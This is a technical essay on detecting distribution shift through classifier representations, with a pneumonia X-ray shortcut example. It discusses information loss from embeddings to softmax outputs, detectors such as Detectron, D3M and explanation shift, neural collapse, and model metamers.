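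Even an unlimited reference batch of old images would only cut the number of new images the test needs by about half, to roughly 3,100.

If the embedding also contained $u$ on its own as a second coordinate, subtracting it from the first would leave the texture, and a test that accounted for the correlation between the two could detect the shift with a couple of dozen images. Separate KS tests on each coordinate would still need thousands. MMD with the usual kernel would too, because differences in $u$ dominate the distances between points. The embedding as a whole may therefore still contain the feature even when the signal is weak in every single coordinate.

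### From the embedding to the softmax output

A classifier computes its output in stages. The embedding is a function of earlier layers. The last layer turns it into logits, which are one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Applying the inequality at each stage gives

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{class}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{softmax}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{logits}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{embedding}} \le \mathrm{TV}_{\text{input}},$$

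where each term is the distance between old and new data at that stage, and "class" means the predicted class alone. A shift that is absent from the embedding is therefore absent from the softmax output too. It also follows that giving a detector the softmax output as well as the embedding adds no information, although giving it an earlier layer might.

One can count the directions lost in the last two stages, from embedding to logits and from logits to probabilities. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) uses the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier that turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 directions in the embedding have no effect on the logits. One more direction adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits. So at least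 1,049 of the 2,048 directions have no effect on the softmax output.

The loss is greater when there are fewer classes. The pneumonia classifier's probabilities depend only on the difference between its two logits, which is a single weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If the embedding has 1,024 coordinates, 1,023 directions have no effect on the output, so a KS test on the softmax output can detect only changes along the remaining direction.

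### Why a smaller representation can still give a better test

The inequality limits the best possible test, but a real detector runs one particular test on a limited batch, and extra coordinates can make that test less sensitive. For example, if an embedding has 1,024 independent coordinates of known variance and a shift moves only one of them by one standard deviation, a test on that coordinate alone needs 16 images per batch. Separate tests on all 1,024 with a Bonferroni correction need about 48. A single test that sums the squared differences over all the coordinates needs about 240, because chance differences in the other 1,023 obscure the real one.

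A test on the softmax output is the most sensitive of the three if the output keeps only the coordinate that moved, but it cannot detect the shift at any batch size if the output discards that coordinate.

This explains how softmax outputs could do better than raw pixels in the *Failing Loudly* benchmark even though they contain no information that the pixels lack. Rabanser and colleagues note that kernel tests lose power in high dimensions, and give this as a reason not to run them directly on images. The method in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compresses a network's features again before scoring an input, to discard information that leads to false positives while keeping what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

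The directions worth keeping depend on the shift. Zöngür and colleagues split the embedding into directions that strongly affect the classifier's output and directions that hardly affect it. For images very different from the training data, the directions with little effect separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the full embedding did. For images closer to the training data, methods that cut or rescale individual activations worked better after those directions were removed. These methods can treat two images with the same output differently, because components that do not affect the output can change which activations are largest.

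### Does a real network lose anything?

The inequality allows the two distances to be equal, so it does not prove that a particular network loses a particular feature. The distances are equal whenever $\phi$ is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same representation.

Some large networks have this property, at least in theory. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove it for a standard class of transformer language models, taking the representation to be the vector at the last token of the prompt. The argument has three steps:

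1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume.
2. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial parameters therefore keep the two prompts apart with probability one.
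3. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region of parameters that has volume into a set that has none, so the property survives any finite number of training steps.

They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

For such a model, every change in the distribution of prompts changes the distribution of the representation, so the limit of 5% power never strictly applies. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the difference, and detecting a tiny one can require an impractically large batch, as the table shows. The representation can therefore contain information about a change that the detector cannot use in practice. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar point about reconstructing a prompt from a model's internal vectors, where exactly one prompt fits but computing it efficiently is hard.

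The theorem also assumes exact real numbers and smooth activation functions. Its conclusion can fail when numbers are rounded. The smallest version of GPT-2 accepts about $2^{15{,}992}$ different full-length prompts, but a vector of 768 numbers stored in 16 bits each can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, so some prompts must share a vector. The theorem also does not cover the many image classifiers that use ReLU, an activation function that is not smooth because it sets every negative value to zero.

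To learn which features a trained network drops, researchers therefore need experiments as well as theories of training, such as the one Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Domain Feature Collapse*.

The argument also does not prove that losing information matters. A version of the inequality for labels states that a representation cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. *Trade-off between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) applies this version to new domains. A representation can contain just as much information about the label without being injective, provided that it predicts the label as well as the input would. For example, a pneumonia classifier that ignores the typeface of the date on an X-ray probably loses nothing it needs. But a representation that keeps everything relevant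 to the label in the old data may not do so in the new data, and without data from the new domain, nobody can design a lossy representation that is guaranteed to do so.

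## When does a change the detector cannot see make the model wrong?

A shift that leaves the distribution of the model's representation unchanged can be harmless, or it can reduce an accurate classifier to chance accuracy. A new typeface for the date on an X-ray, for example, does no harm if it doesn't affect the representation. The outcome depends on whether the representation contains all the information in the input that is relevant to the label.

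### When a missed shift is harmless

Let $h$ be the part of the model that turns a representation into a predicted class, so that the model predicts $h(\phi(x))$. Suppose that the label depends on the input only through $\phi(x)$, and in the same way before and after the shift. In other words, one function $g$ gives the label probabilities for every input that occurs in the old or the new data:

$$p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x) = g(y \mid \phi(x)).$$

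The chance of an error on an input with representation $z$ is then $r(z) = 1 - g(h(z) \mid z)$ in both periods, and the two error rates are

$$\mathrm{err}_P = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\phi}[r(z)], \qquad \mathrm{err}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_\phi}[r(z)].$$

If $P_\phi = Q_\phi$, these are the same number, so the shift leaves the error rate unchanged.

The argument also applies to small changes. Because $r(z)$ lies between 0 and 1, the two error rates cannot differ by more than $\mathrm{TV}(P_\phi, Q_\phi)$. A drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy therefore requires a total variation distance of at least 0.1 between the old and new distributions of representations. When the condition holds, a shift can lower the model's accuracy only by changing the distribution that the detector monitors, which is a good argument for reusing the model.

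But few real classifiers meet this condition when $\phi(x)$ is the softmax output. It implies that a radiologist who already knew the classifier's probabilities could learn nothing more about the diagnosis from the image. High accuracy on the old data doesn't establish the condition, as the next example shows.

### A shortcut that stops working

Suppose half of the X-rays in a training set show pneumonia. Let $C$ be 1 if the lungs show the haze of pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and for simplicity assume that $C$ determines the diagnosis. Let $S$ be 1 if the image carries a mark that the hospital's portable scanner prints on every picture, and 0 otherwise. Staff use the portable scanner mostly for patients too ill to stand, so $S$ equals $C$ in 95% of the training images. $C$ is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the true label. $S$ is a shortcut feature, which correlates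 with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The classifier has learned to use only the mark, so $\phi(x) = S$.

The hospital then starts using the portable scanner for a random half of patients. $C$ and $S$ become independent, and each still equals 1 with probability $1/2$.

| Haze ($C$) | Mark ($S$) | Share of old images | Share of new images | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
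| Yes | Yes | 47.5% | 25% | Correct |
| No | No | 47.5% | 25% | Correct |
| Yes | No | 2.5% | 25% | Wrong |
| No | Yes | 2.5% | 25% | Wrong |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Yet $S$ is a fair coin in both periods, so a test on the model's representation at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time, whatever the size of the batch. (The same test would miss an improvement. If the mark came to match the haze in every image, accuracy would rise to 100% and the distribution of $S$ would still not move.)

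The inputs have changed a lot. Each of the four shares in the table moves by 0.225, so the total variation distance on the pair $(C, S)$ is half of $4 \times 0.225$, or 0.45. A test that uses both features together can detect this easily. The haze and the mark disagree in 5% of old images and 50% of new ones. A detector that raises an alarm when they disagree in at least three of ten new images has a false alarm rate of about 1% and catches the shift about 95% of the time. This is a best case, since a detector on real images would first have to find the haze and the mark among tens of thousands of pixel values.

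A detector with access to the raw inputs can still miss the change if it tests one feature at a time. $C$ and $S$ each take their two values equally often before and after the change, so separate KS tests on them have no more power than a test on the model's output. A domain classifier that can represent "the haze and the mark disagree" will tell old images from new with 72.5% accuracy. But a domain classifier can also fail. Logistic regression on $C$ and $S$ does no better than chance, because it uses only a weighted sum of the two and neither average has changed.

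Suppose pneumonia also becomes much more common, so that $C$ equals 1 in 90% of new cases, while $S$ remains an independent fair coin. The model's accuracy is again 50%, and the distance on the pair is again 0.45. But the share of images with haze has risen from 50% to 90%, and a test on $C$ alone can usually detect that with about 20 images per batch. One-feature tests on raw inputs can therefore detect a shift that changes how common a feature is, but not one that changes only which features occur together. Monitoring the model's output doesn't help in either case, because the model flags half of the patients throughout, even when the true prevalence rises from 50% to 90%.

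### How covariate shift becomes concept drift

In the first version of the example, haze means pneumonia both before and after the change, so the relation of label to image stays the same. By the usual definition, this is pure covariate shift. Among images with the mark, however, the share with pneumonia falls from 95% to 50%, so the relation of label to *representation* does change. For a detector that receives only $S$, the hospital's new scanning policy amounts to concept drift, which no test on unlabelled inputs can find.

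Johansson and colleagues make this point in general. They study domain adaptation, in which developers have labels for the old data but not for the new data on which the model has to work. The probability of a label given a representation $z$ is an average over all the inputs that $\phi$ maps to $z$. For the new data it is

$$q(y \mid z) = \frac{\int_{\phi^{-1}(z)} p(y \mid x)\, q(x)\, dx}{\int_{\phi^{-1}(z)} q(x)\, dx},$$

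and for the old data $p(x)$ replaces $q(x)$. The mix of inputs behind $z$ can change, and the average then changes with it, even though $p(y \mid x)$ is the same throughout. The average stays fixed if all the inputs behind $z$ have the same label probabilities, which is the harmlessness condition again. Without some such assumption about the labels, only an invertible $\phi$ guarantees it.

Their square example, described earlier, also shows how bad the result can be. Points in the upper half have label 1 and points in the lower half have label 0. The old points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so an old point has label 1 exactly when it is on the left. A model that keeps only the horizontal coordinate can learn the rule "left means 1" and make no errors on the old points. The new points lie in the lower-left and upper-right quarters, where that rule is always wrong. A model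 that keeps only the vertical coordinate learns "up means 1", which is always right for both the old and new points.

Both models have zero error on the old data, and neither coordinate's distribution changes. So nothing in the old data or the unlabelled new data shows which model is now perfect and which is always wrong.

Johansson and colleagues then prove a bound on the error rate that gives this hidden damage a term of its own. In simplified notation,

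$$\mathrm{err}_Q \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\, w(z)\, \ell \,\big] \;+\; d_{\mathrm{supp}} \;+\; \eta.$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first term is the error on the old data, weighted by $w(z)$ to make the old representations resemble the new ones. The second penalizes new inputs whose representations were rare in the old data. Developers can estimate both without new labels. The third, $\eta$, is the model's error on the new data minus the error it would have if labels still followed their old relation to the representation. Computing it requires labels from the new data.

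For the classifier that reads the scanner's mark, the first term is 5%, the second is zero and $\eta$ is 45%. For the model that keeps the horizontal coordinate, the first two terms are zero and $\eta$ is 100%. In both cases, the entire increase in error is in $\eta$, which nobody can observe.

An experiment by Johansson and colleagues suggests that trained networks have this problem too. They used a method that penalises a network whenever a second network can tell old images from new ones by their embeddings. The old data were MNIST digits, and the new data were the same kind of images but left out some of the digits. The more digits they left out, the more errors the network made on the new data. They then kept the embeddings fixed and refitted only the final prediction step, using the true labels of the new data. This made the network almost as accurate as one trained on those labels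 from the start. The embeddings had evidently kept most of the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the original prediction step no longer interpreted it correctly. Monitoring a model trained this way through its embeddings is especially risky, because the training minimises the same difference that the detector looks for.

*A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (Oda, 2026) restates the problem for systems in which several tasks share one frozen encoder. The label can depend on the input in the same way in two tasks but depend on the embedding in different ways. Oda rules this out by requiring common factoring, which is essentially the harmlessness condition that a single $g$ must give the label probabilities from the embedding in both tasks. An embedding can contain all the relevant information in each task separately and still fail this condition. In the square, for instance,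 the horizontal coordinate completely determines the label in both the old and the new data, but by opposite rules.

Oda treats common factoring as an assumption that developers have to test, and proposes a test that needs labels from both tasks. The test trains two classifiers to tell the tasks apart, one from the embedding alone and one from the embedding and the label. If the label helps, the relation between label and embedding differs between the tasks. On MNIST, the measured difference stayed within about 0.013 of zero when Oda rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, and it grew with the number of classes whose labels Oda permuted. The rotation result is weaker than it looks, because the measure gives no weight to regions where the two sets of embeddings do not overlap. The encoder's own predictions cannot replace the labels, because a prediction computed from an input adds no information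 to that input.

### Can a detector flag only the harmful shifts?

Hospitals want an alarm only when accuracy has fallen. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a quantity one can compute without labels that changes if and only if the model deteriorates.

The square shows that no such quantity exists without further assumptions. The model with the rule "left means 1" is always wrong on the new data if the true rule is "up means 1", and always right if the true rule is "left means 1". The old labels and all the unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any detector must give the same output in both. Detectors of harmful shift therefore need an assumption about which shifts are risky. Two prominent approaches make different assumptions.

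### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan call a covariate shift harmful if it may weaken a model's ability to generalise. Their detector, Detectron, which they present in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), treats a model as being at risk when other classifiers that fit the old data equally well contradict it on the new data. It works as follows:

1. Train new classifiers to predict the true labels of the old data and to contradict the monitored model on the new batch. Fitting the old data takes priority.
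2. Record the share of the new batch on which they contradict the model.
3. Repeat the procedure with held-out batches of old data in place of the new batch, to learn what disagreement rate is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if the rate on the new batch is unusually high.

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, a classifier can hardly disagree with an accurate model on the new inputs without also making mistakes on the old data.

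Detectron can detect the failed shortcut if its new classifiers learn from raw images. The 5% of old images in which haze and mark disagree show that the haze determines the label, so a classifier that fits the old labels well will use the haze. It will disagree with the monitored model on about one image in a batch of 20 unshifted images, and on about ten in a batch of 20 shifted images.

Detectron can also identify when the same shift is harmless. Suppose the monitored model uses the haze, as it should. A new classifier that fits the old labels will also use the haze and will agree with the model on every new image. Detectron then raises no more alarms than usual, even though a joint test on the raw inputs would detect the change in scanning policy.

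This depends on the old data containing enough exceptions to separate the core feature from the shortcut, and the square contains none. Whichever of the two rules the monitored model uses, Detectron can train a classifier that uses the other one, fits all the old labels and disagrees with the model on every new point. It would therefore raise an alarm both for the perfect model and for the one that is always wrong. Nobody can distinguish these cases without labels, so raising an alarm in both is safer than raising none.

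Detectron loses its advantage when the embeddings are frozen. If its new classifiers receive only $S$, they cannot learn to use the haze, and $S$ still takes each of its two values half the time in the new images. The old data's labels do not help, and the test's power is 5%. Ginsberg and colleagues note that Detectron loses power when its classifiers are too simple to represent the true rule. If the embedding lacks the core feature, every classifier built on it has this limit, however complex the classifier is. Fine-tuning a copy of the monitored network avoids the limit only if the training also changes the layers that discard the haze.

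This matters because the successors of Detectron that need less compute tend not to retrain those layers. CALD, the detector for tabular models described earlier, retrains only the decoder. D3M, proposed by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, retrains nothing after deployment. The model's last layer turns each embedding into a probability distribution over logits, instead of a single set of logits. D3M draws many sets of logits, samples a predicted class from each, and finds the draw that contradicts the model's usual predictions most often across the batch. It raises an alarm if this maximum disagreement is higher than it normally is on old data. All of these steps start from the embedding, so D3M would miss the failed shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that working only in the last layer also makes the draws mostly agree with one another, and they compensate by flattening the class probabilities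 and sampling the class from them.

They compared D3M with Detectron and other detectors on three datasets in which a shift is known to reduce accuracy:

- heart disease records from different hospitals
- CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that differs subtly from CIFAR-10
- Camelyon17, a set of lymph node images from hospitals that stain and scan tissue differently

The table gives the share of shifted batches that each detector caught, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

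| Detector | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

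The two disagreement-based methods are clearly the best on small batches of images. On CIFAR-10.1, BBSD and the domain classifier did little or no better than chance even with 50 images, while Detectron detected 83% of the shifted batches. On the heart disease data, however, the best detector at 50 records was a domain classifier that used no information from the monitored model, and D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

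D3M comes close to Detectron in most columns, but this does not show that frozen embeddings are safe, because the three datasets are standard benchmarks and nobody chose them to test shifts that are absent from the model's embedding. The change in staining evidently affects the embedding, since D3M detects it from as few as ten images.

Every shift in the table is harmful, so the table also cannot show whether the detectors ignore harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing shares of patients outside that age range. Performance fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected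 the shift.

Another way to reduce the computation Detectron needs is to generate the new classifiers instead of training them. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) train a generative model that outputs neural network weights and apply it to detecting harmful covariate shift, where it outperformed the closest comparable baseline. In principle, this could keep the advantage of raw inputs, provided that the generated weights include the early layers and some of the generated networks use the core feature.

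### Explanation shift

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a change matters if it alters how the model arrives at its predictions. The method computes Shapley values for each input, which divide the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction among the input's features. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $a_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_j$ is its mean. The detector is a logistic regression trained to distinguish the Shapley values of new inputs from those of held-out old inputs. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the detector reports no shift.

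Shapley values are a representation that contains more information than the model's output. They add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two inputs with different predictions must have different Shapley values, but inputs with the same prediction can have different Shapley values too. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, the distribution of the sum stays the same and a test on the predictions detects no change, but the Shapley values of both features change.

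A feature that has no effect on the prediction gets a Shapley value of zero, and Mougan and colleagues count this as an advantage. In one experiment, they trained a model on three features, one of which was unrelated to the target, and then moved that feature by one standard deviation. With 50,000 samples, a KS test on the raw feature detected the change, while tests on the predictions and the Shapley values did not. This is the right result for an irrelevant feature, but a core feature that the model wrongly ignores can also get a Shapley value of zero.

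The experiment on correlated features doesn't address this problem. It raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2, which leaves the distribution of each feature unchanged. KS tests on the features missed the shift, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while KS tests on the Shapley values detected it, with p-values below $10^{-147}$. But the model had learned to predict the product of the two features, so it already used the relation that changed. Its average prediction would have risen from about 0 to about 0.2, so a test on the predictions could also have detected the shift.

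For the classifier that reads the scanner's mark, the result depends on how one computes the Shapley values. The simplest version considers only what the model does with each feature, so the haze always gets a value of zero. The values for the mark have the same distribution as before, so the detector misses the shift.

A second version accounts for correlations in the old data. An image with haze usually has the mark, so the haze gets some of the credit for the prediction even though the model never uses it. If the model outputs 1 for images with the mark and 0 for the rest, the mark's Shapley value is 0.275 in an image with both mark and haze, and 0.725 in an image with the mark but no haze. The mark has a value of 0.725 or -0.725 in 5% of the old images and 50% of the new ones, so a KS test on the mark's Shapley values would detect the shift. The logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues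 use would still miss it, because each feature's average Shapley value stays the same.

They use the second version for linear models. For decision-tree models they use a different approximation, which assigns zero to any feature the trees never use. If the explanation takes frozen embeddings as input instead of raw features, none of these choices matters, because the Shapley values are then functions of $\phi(x)$ and have the same distribution before and after the shift.

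The method is most useful in practice for helping people understand a shift. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 California data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then compared its explanations there with its explanations for other places in 2018. The explanations for Puerto Rico differed most, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference. Their method does not predict how much accuracy falls, and they state that it cannot detect concept drift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis on the same method, finds that it detects shifts in the inputs better than the best baselines, but leaves open how useful it is for images and text.

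## Why do trained models drop features, and how much do they drop?

The classifier that uses only the scanner's mark is an invented, extreme case. Training pushes real networks in the same direction because it improves only their predictions on the training data. But the loss of features is usually partial. In several experiments, a network's output did not reflect a core feature that its embedding still contained, which is a reason to prefer tests on embeddings to tests on softmax outputs.

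### What the training objective leaves out

Most classifiers train by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. A feature that adds nothing to what the classifier already uses doesn't reduce this loss, even if that feature determines the label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, express this with mutual information, which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. It is $I(a; b) = H(a) - H(a \mid b)$, where the entropy $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about $a$ and $H(a \mid b)$ is the uncertainty that remains after one learns $b$. They built an invertible network, which loses nothing because one can run it backwards to recover the input. Its final vector has two parts: the logits $z_s$, which determine the prediction, and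 the other coordinates $z_n$, which the classifier does not use. The information about the label splits in the same way:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once the logits predict the training labels, the second term is close to zero, so moving another clue from $z_n$ into $z_s$ would barely reduce the loss. In the hospital example, the diagnosis has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mark alone provides 0.71 bits. The haze determines the diagnosis completely, but it can add at most the remaining 0.29 bits.

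### Why easy features come first

Shortcut learning is the tendency of networks to rely on easily extracted features that predict the label in the training data. A calculation shows how one feature can slow the learning of another. Suppose a logistic regression computes the probability $p$ of pneumonia from the haze $C$ and the mark $S$, each coded as 1 or −1. Let $t$ be 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent increases the weight on the haze in proportion to the average of $(t - p)\,C$.

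At the start, $p$ is 0.5 for every image, and this average is 0.5. Now suppose the classifier learns the mark first, because the mark is a simple shape in a fixed place. It settles on $p = 0.95$ for images with the mark and $p = 0.05$ for the rest. Its error is 0.05 on the 95% of images where haze and mark agree, and 0.95 on the others, so the average is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095.$$

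The pressure to use the haze has fallen by four fifths, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of images where the mark and the haze disagree. If they agreed in 99% of images, the pressure would be 0.02. If they agreed in all of them, it would approach zero as the classifier became more confident.

Research on real training supports the assumption that networks learn shortcuts first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified model of a network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature early in training. In the experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks took longer to learn core features when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and the group for the core feature eventually emerged. However, developers may stop training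 before then, and the slower learning was associated with worse performance on datasets of limited size.

Which feature is easiest for a network to learn may depend on its state before training. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which several features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks mainly represented the feature that a linear classifier could most easily read from the untrained network.

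### Neural collapse

Another pressure acts late in training. In neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, the embeddings of all the training images in a class converge on the class mean. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measure it with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\, \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

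where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means themselves, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The value falls to zero as the spread within classes disappears. If the pneumonia classifier collapsed completely, its 1,024 numbers would take only two distinct values on the training images, one for each class. The embedding would then contain no more information than the label.

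Such a complete loss is unlikely in a deployed model. Earlier research that Hill and colleagues cite found collapse on training images but not on held-out ones. Hill and colleagues also looked for collapse on four standard image and text benchmarks, and it did not seem to occur within the usual number of training epochs.

If the embeddings of training images have collapsed more than those of held-out images, a test that compares training embeddings with those of new inputs can raise an alarm even when nothing has shifted. Held-out data from the same period are a safer reference.

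### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about features that, unlike shortcuts, are unrelated to the label. They consider a classifier trained on images from one domain, such as chest X-rays or satellite photographs, and divide each input $x$ into two parts. The class features $x_y$ determine the label. The domain features $x_d$ are the smallest set of features that identifies the domain, and are by definition independent of $x_y$. For example, if every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help diagnose pneumonia.

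The theorem models training as the minimisation of an information bottleneck objective, an idea that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y).$$

Here $z$ is the representation, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between keeping little information about the input and keeping much about the label. A representation is *sufficient* if the input reveals nothing more about the label than $z$ does, so that $I(x; y \mid z) = 0$. According to the theorem, every sufficient representation that minimises $\mathcal{L}$ satisfies

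$$I(x_d; z) = 0,$$

which means that it contains no information about the domain features.

Yang and colleagues prove this by comparing representations that depend on the class features, the domain features or both. Under their assumptions, a shorter argument reaches the same result:

1. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $I(x; z) = H(z)$.
2. Every sufficient representation has the same $I(z; y)$, equal to $I(x; y)$. Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ among them therefore means minimising $H(z)$.
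3. A sufficient $z$ needs at least enough entropy to specify the label, so $H(z) \ge H(y)$. The label itself reaches this minimum.
4. At the minimum, $H(z \mid y) = H(z) - I(z; y) = 0$, so $z$ is a function of the label. The label depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$, so $z$ is independent of $x_d$ too.

The last step shows that the idealisation is strong. The optimal representation contains only the label, so it discards the patient's size and the position and severity of the haze along with the domain features. A batch test on it could only compare the shares of each predicted class.

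### From full to partial collapse

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, and use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to partial compression. The inequality gives a minimum error rate for anyone who tries to guess one variable from another. For two equally common domains, guessing the domain $d$ from $z$ with error rate $e$ requires

$$H_b(e) \ge 1 - I(d; z), \qquad H_b(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1 - e) \log_2 (1 - e).$$

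If $z$ contains 0.5 bits of information about the domain, the error rate is at least 11%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, and with 0.01 bits at least 44%, close to the 50% of random guessing.

This limit applies to single inputs, but a batch test can combine weak evidence from many. With 0.01 bits per image, a domain classifier could still reach about 56% accuracy. It would then classify about 560 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, far above the threshold for significance at the 5% level in a binomial test. Partial collapse is therefore a greater problem for single-input scores than for batch tests.

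Yang and colleagues also use the inequality in reverse. If a detector separates two domains well, the representation must contain at least a certain amount of information about the domain. They used this to compare supervised and pretrained representations, but acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information directly or prove that it was zero. Poor separation proves much less, because the information may be present in a form that the detector does not use.

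### How realistic are the assumptions?

The compression assumption is the most obvious weakness. Yang and colleagues write that some compression always occurs, but the language models that Nikolaou and colleagues studied are a counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic. Real image classifiers also keep information beyond the label. DriftLens detected blur from a classifier's embeddings, and in the experiments that accompany the theorem, a Mahalanobis score on supervised embeddings still flagged most images from other domains.

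The independence assumption excludes many real cases. For example, the portable scanner's mark identifies where an image came from but is also related to the diagnosis, so a network may keep the mark and drop the haze. The theorem does not cover this kind of loss, which is more dangerous because the haze determines the label.

The theorem also applies only to the training distribution, because mutual information depends on the distribution of the inputs. It implies that $z$ does not vary with the domain features over the values they take in training, but it does not constrain how the network responds to values that never occurred. Even full collapse on the training data would therefore not prove that a detector would miss a new domain. For example, $z$ could be unaffected by the textures a classifier's old scanner produced and still change strongly with the texture of a new one.

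The theorem is most persuasive as an explanation of why training doesn't protect features from being dropped. The training objective does nothing to maintain a network's response to a new scanner, so whether the network responds depends on chance, architecture and earlier training. How much a particular network has lost has to be measured.

### Changing an image without changing the output

One way to measure the loss is to look for different inputs that a network maps to the same numbers. The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues makes this easy. They took the logits $z_s$ from one image and the unused coordinates $z_n$ from another, joined them and ran the network backwards:

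$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n).$$

They did this for MNIST digits and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each new image looked like the one that supplied the unused coordinates, but the classifier gave it exactly the same logits as the other image. So one can replace the visible content of a photograph without changing any of the 1,000 class probabilities. The network was about as accurate as the standard ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search produced similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152, though the logits matched only approximately.

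In a simpler experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a small sphere from points on a sphere ten times as large, in 100 dimensions. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on the coordinates the network did not use, did not make this mistake in the same region.

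The paper's abstract describes the hidden activations as unchanged, but the experiments hold only the logits fixed. In an invertible network, two different images always have different full final vectors, so those vectors still contained the information that the logits lacked. The results are therefore evidence against tests on softmax outputs, but provide little evidence about tests on embeddings.

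### Matching the inner layers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the inner layers. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound, but may look or sound quite different. To make one, they started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of the natural input. In the networks they studied, all later layers matched too. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of natural inputs and the network assigned it to the same class as the natural input.

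They then asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments, people recognised metamers from early layers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise but did not make them fully recognisable.

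Four self-supervised networks also produced late-layer metamers that people could not recognise, so supervised training was at most part of the cause. An independent encoder therefore has large blind spots of its own, even if it was never trained on the monitored model's task.

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks share blind spots by showing each network's metamers to the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and across all the networks, metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. So much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. This is encouraging for monitoring with a second encoder, because a network that assigns the metamer and the original to different classes must have different activations for them.

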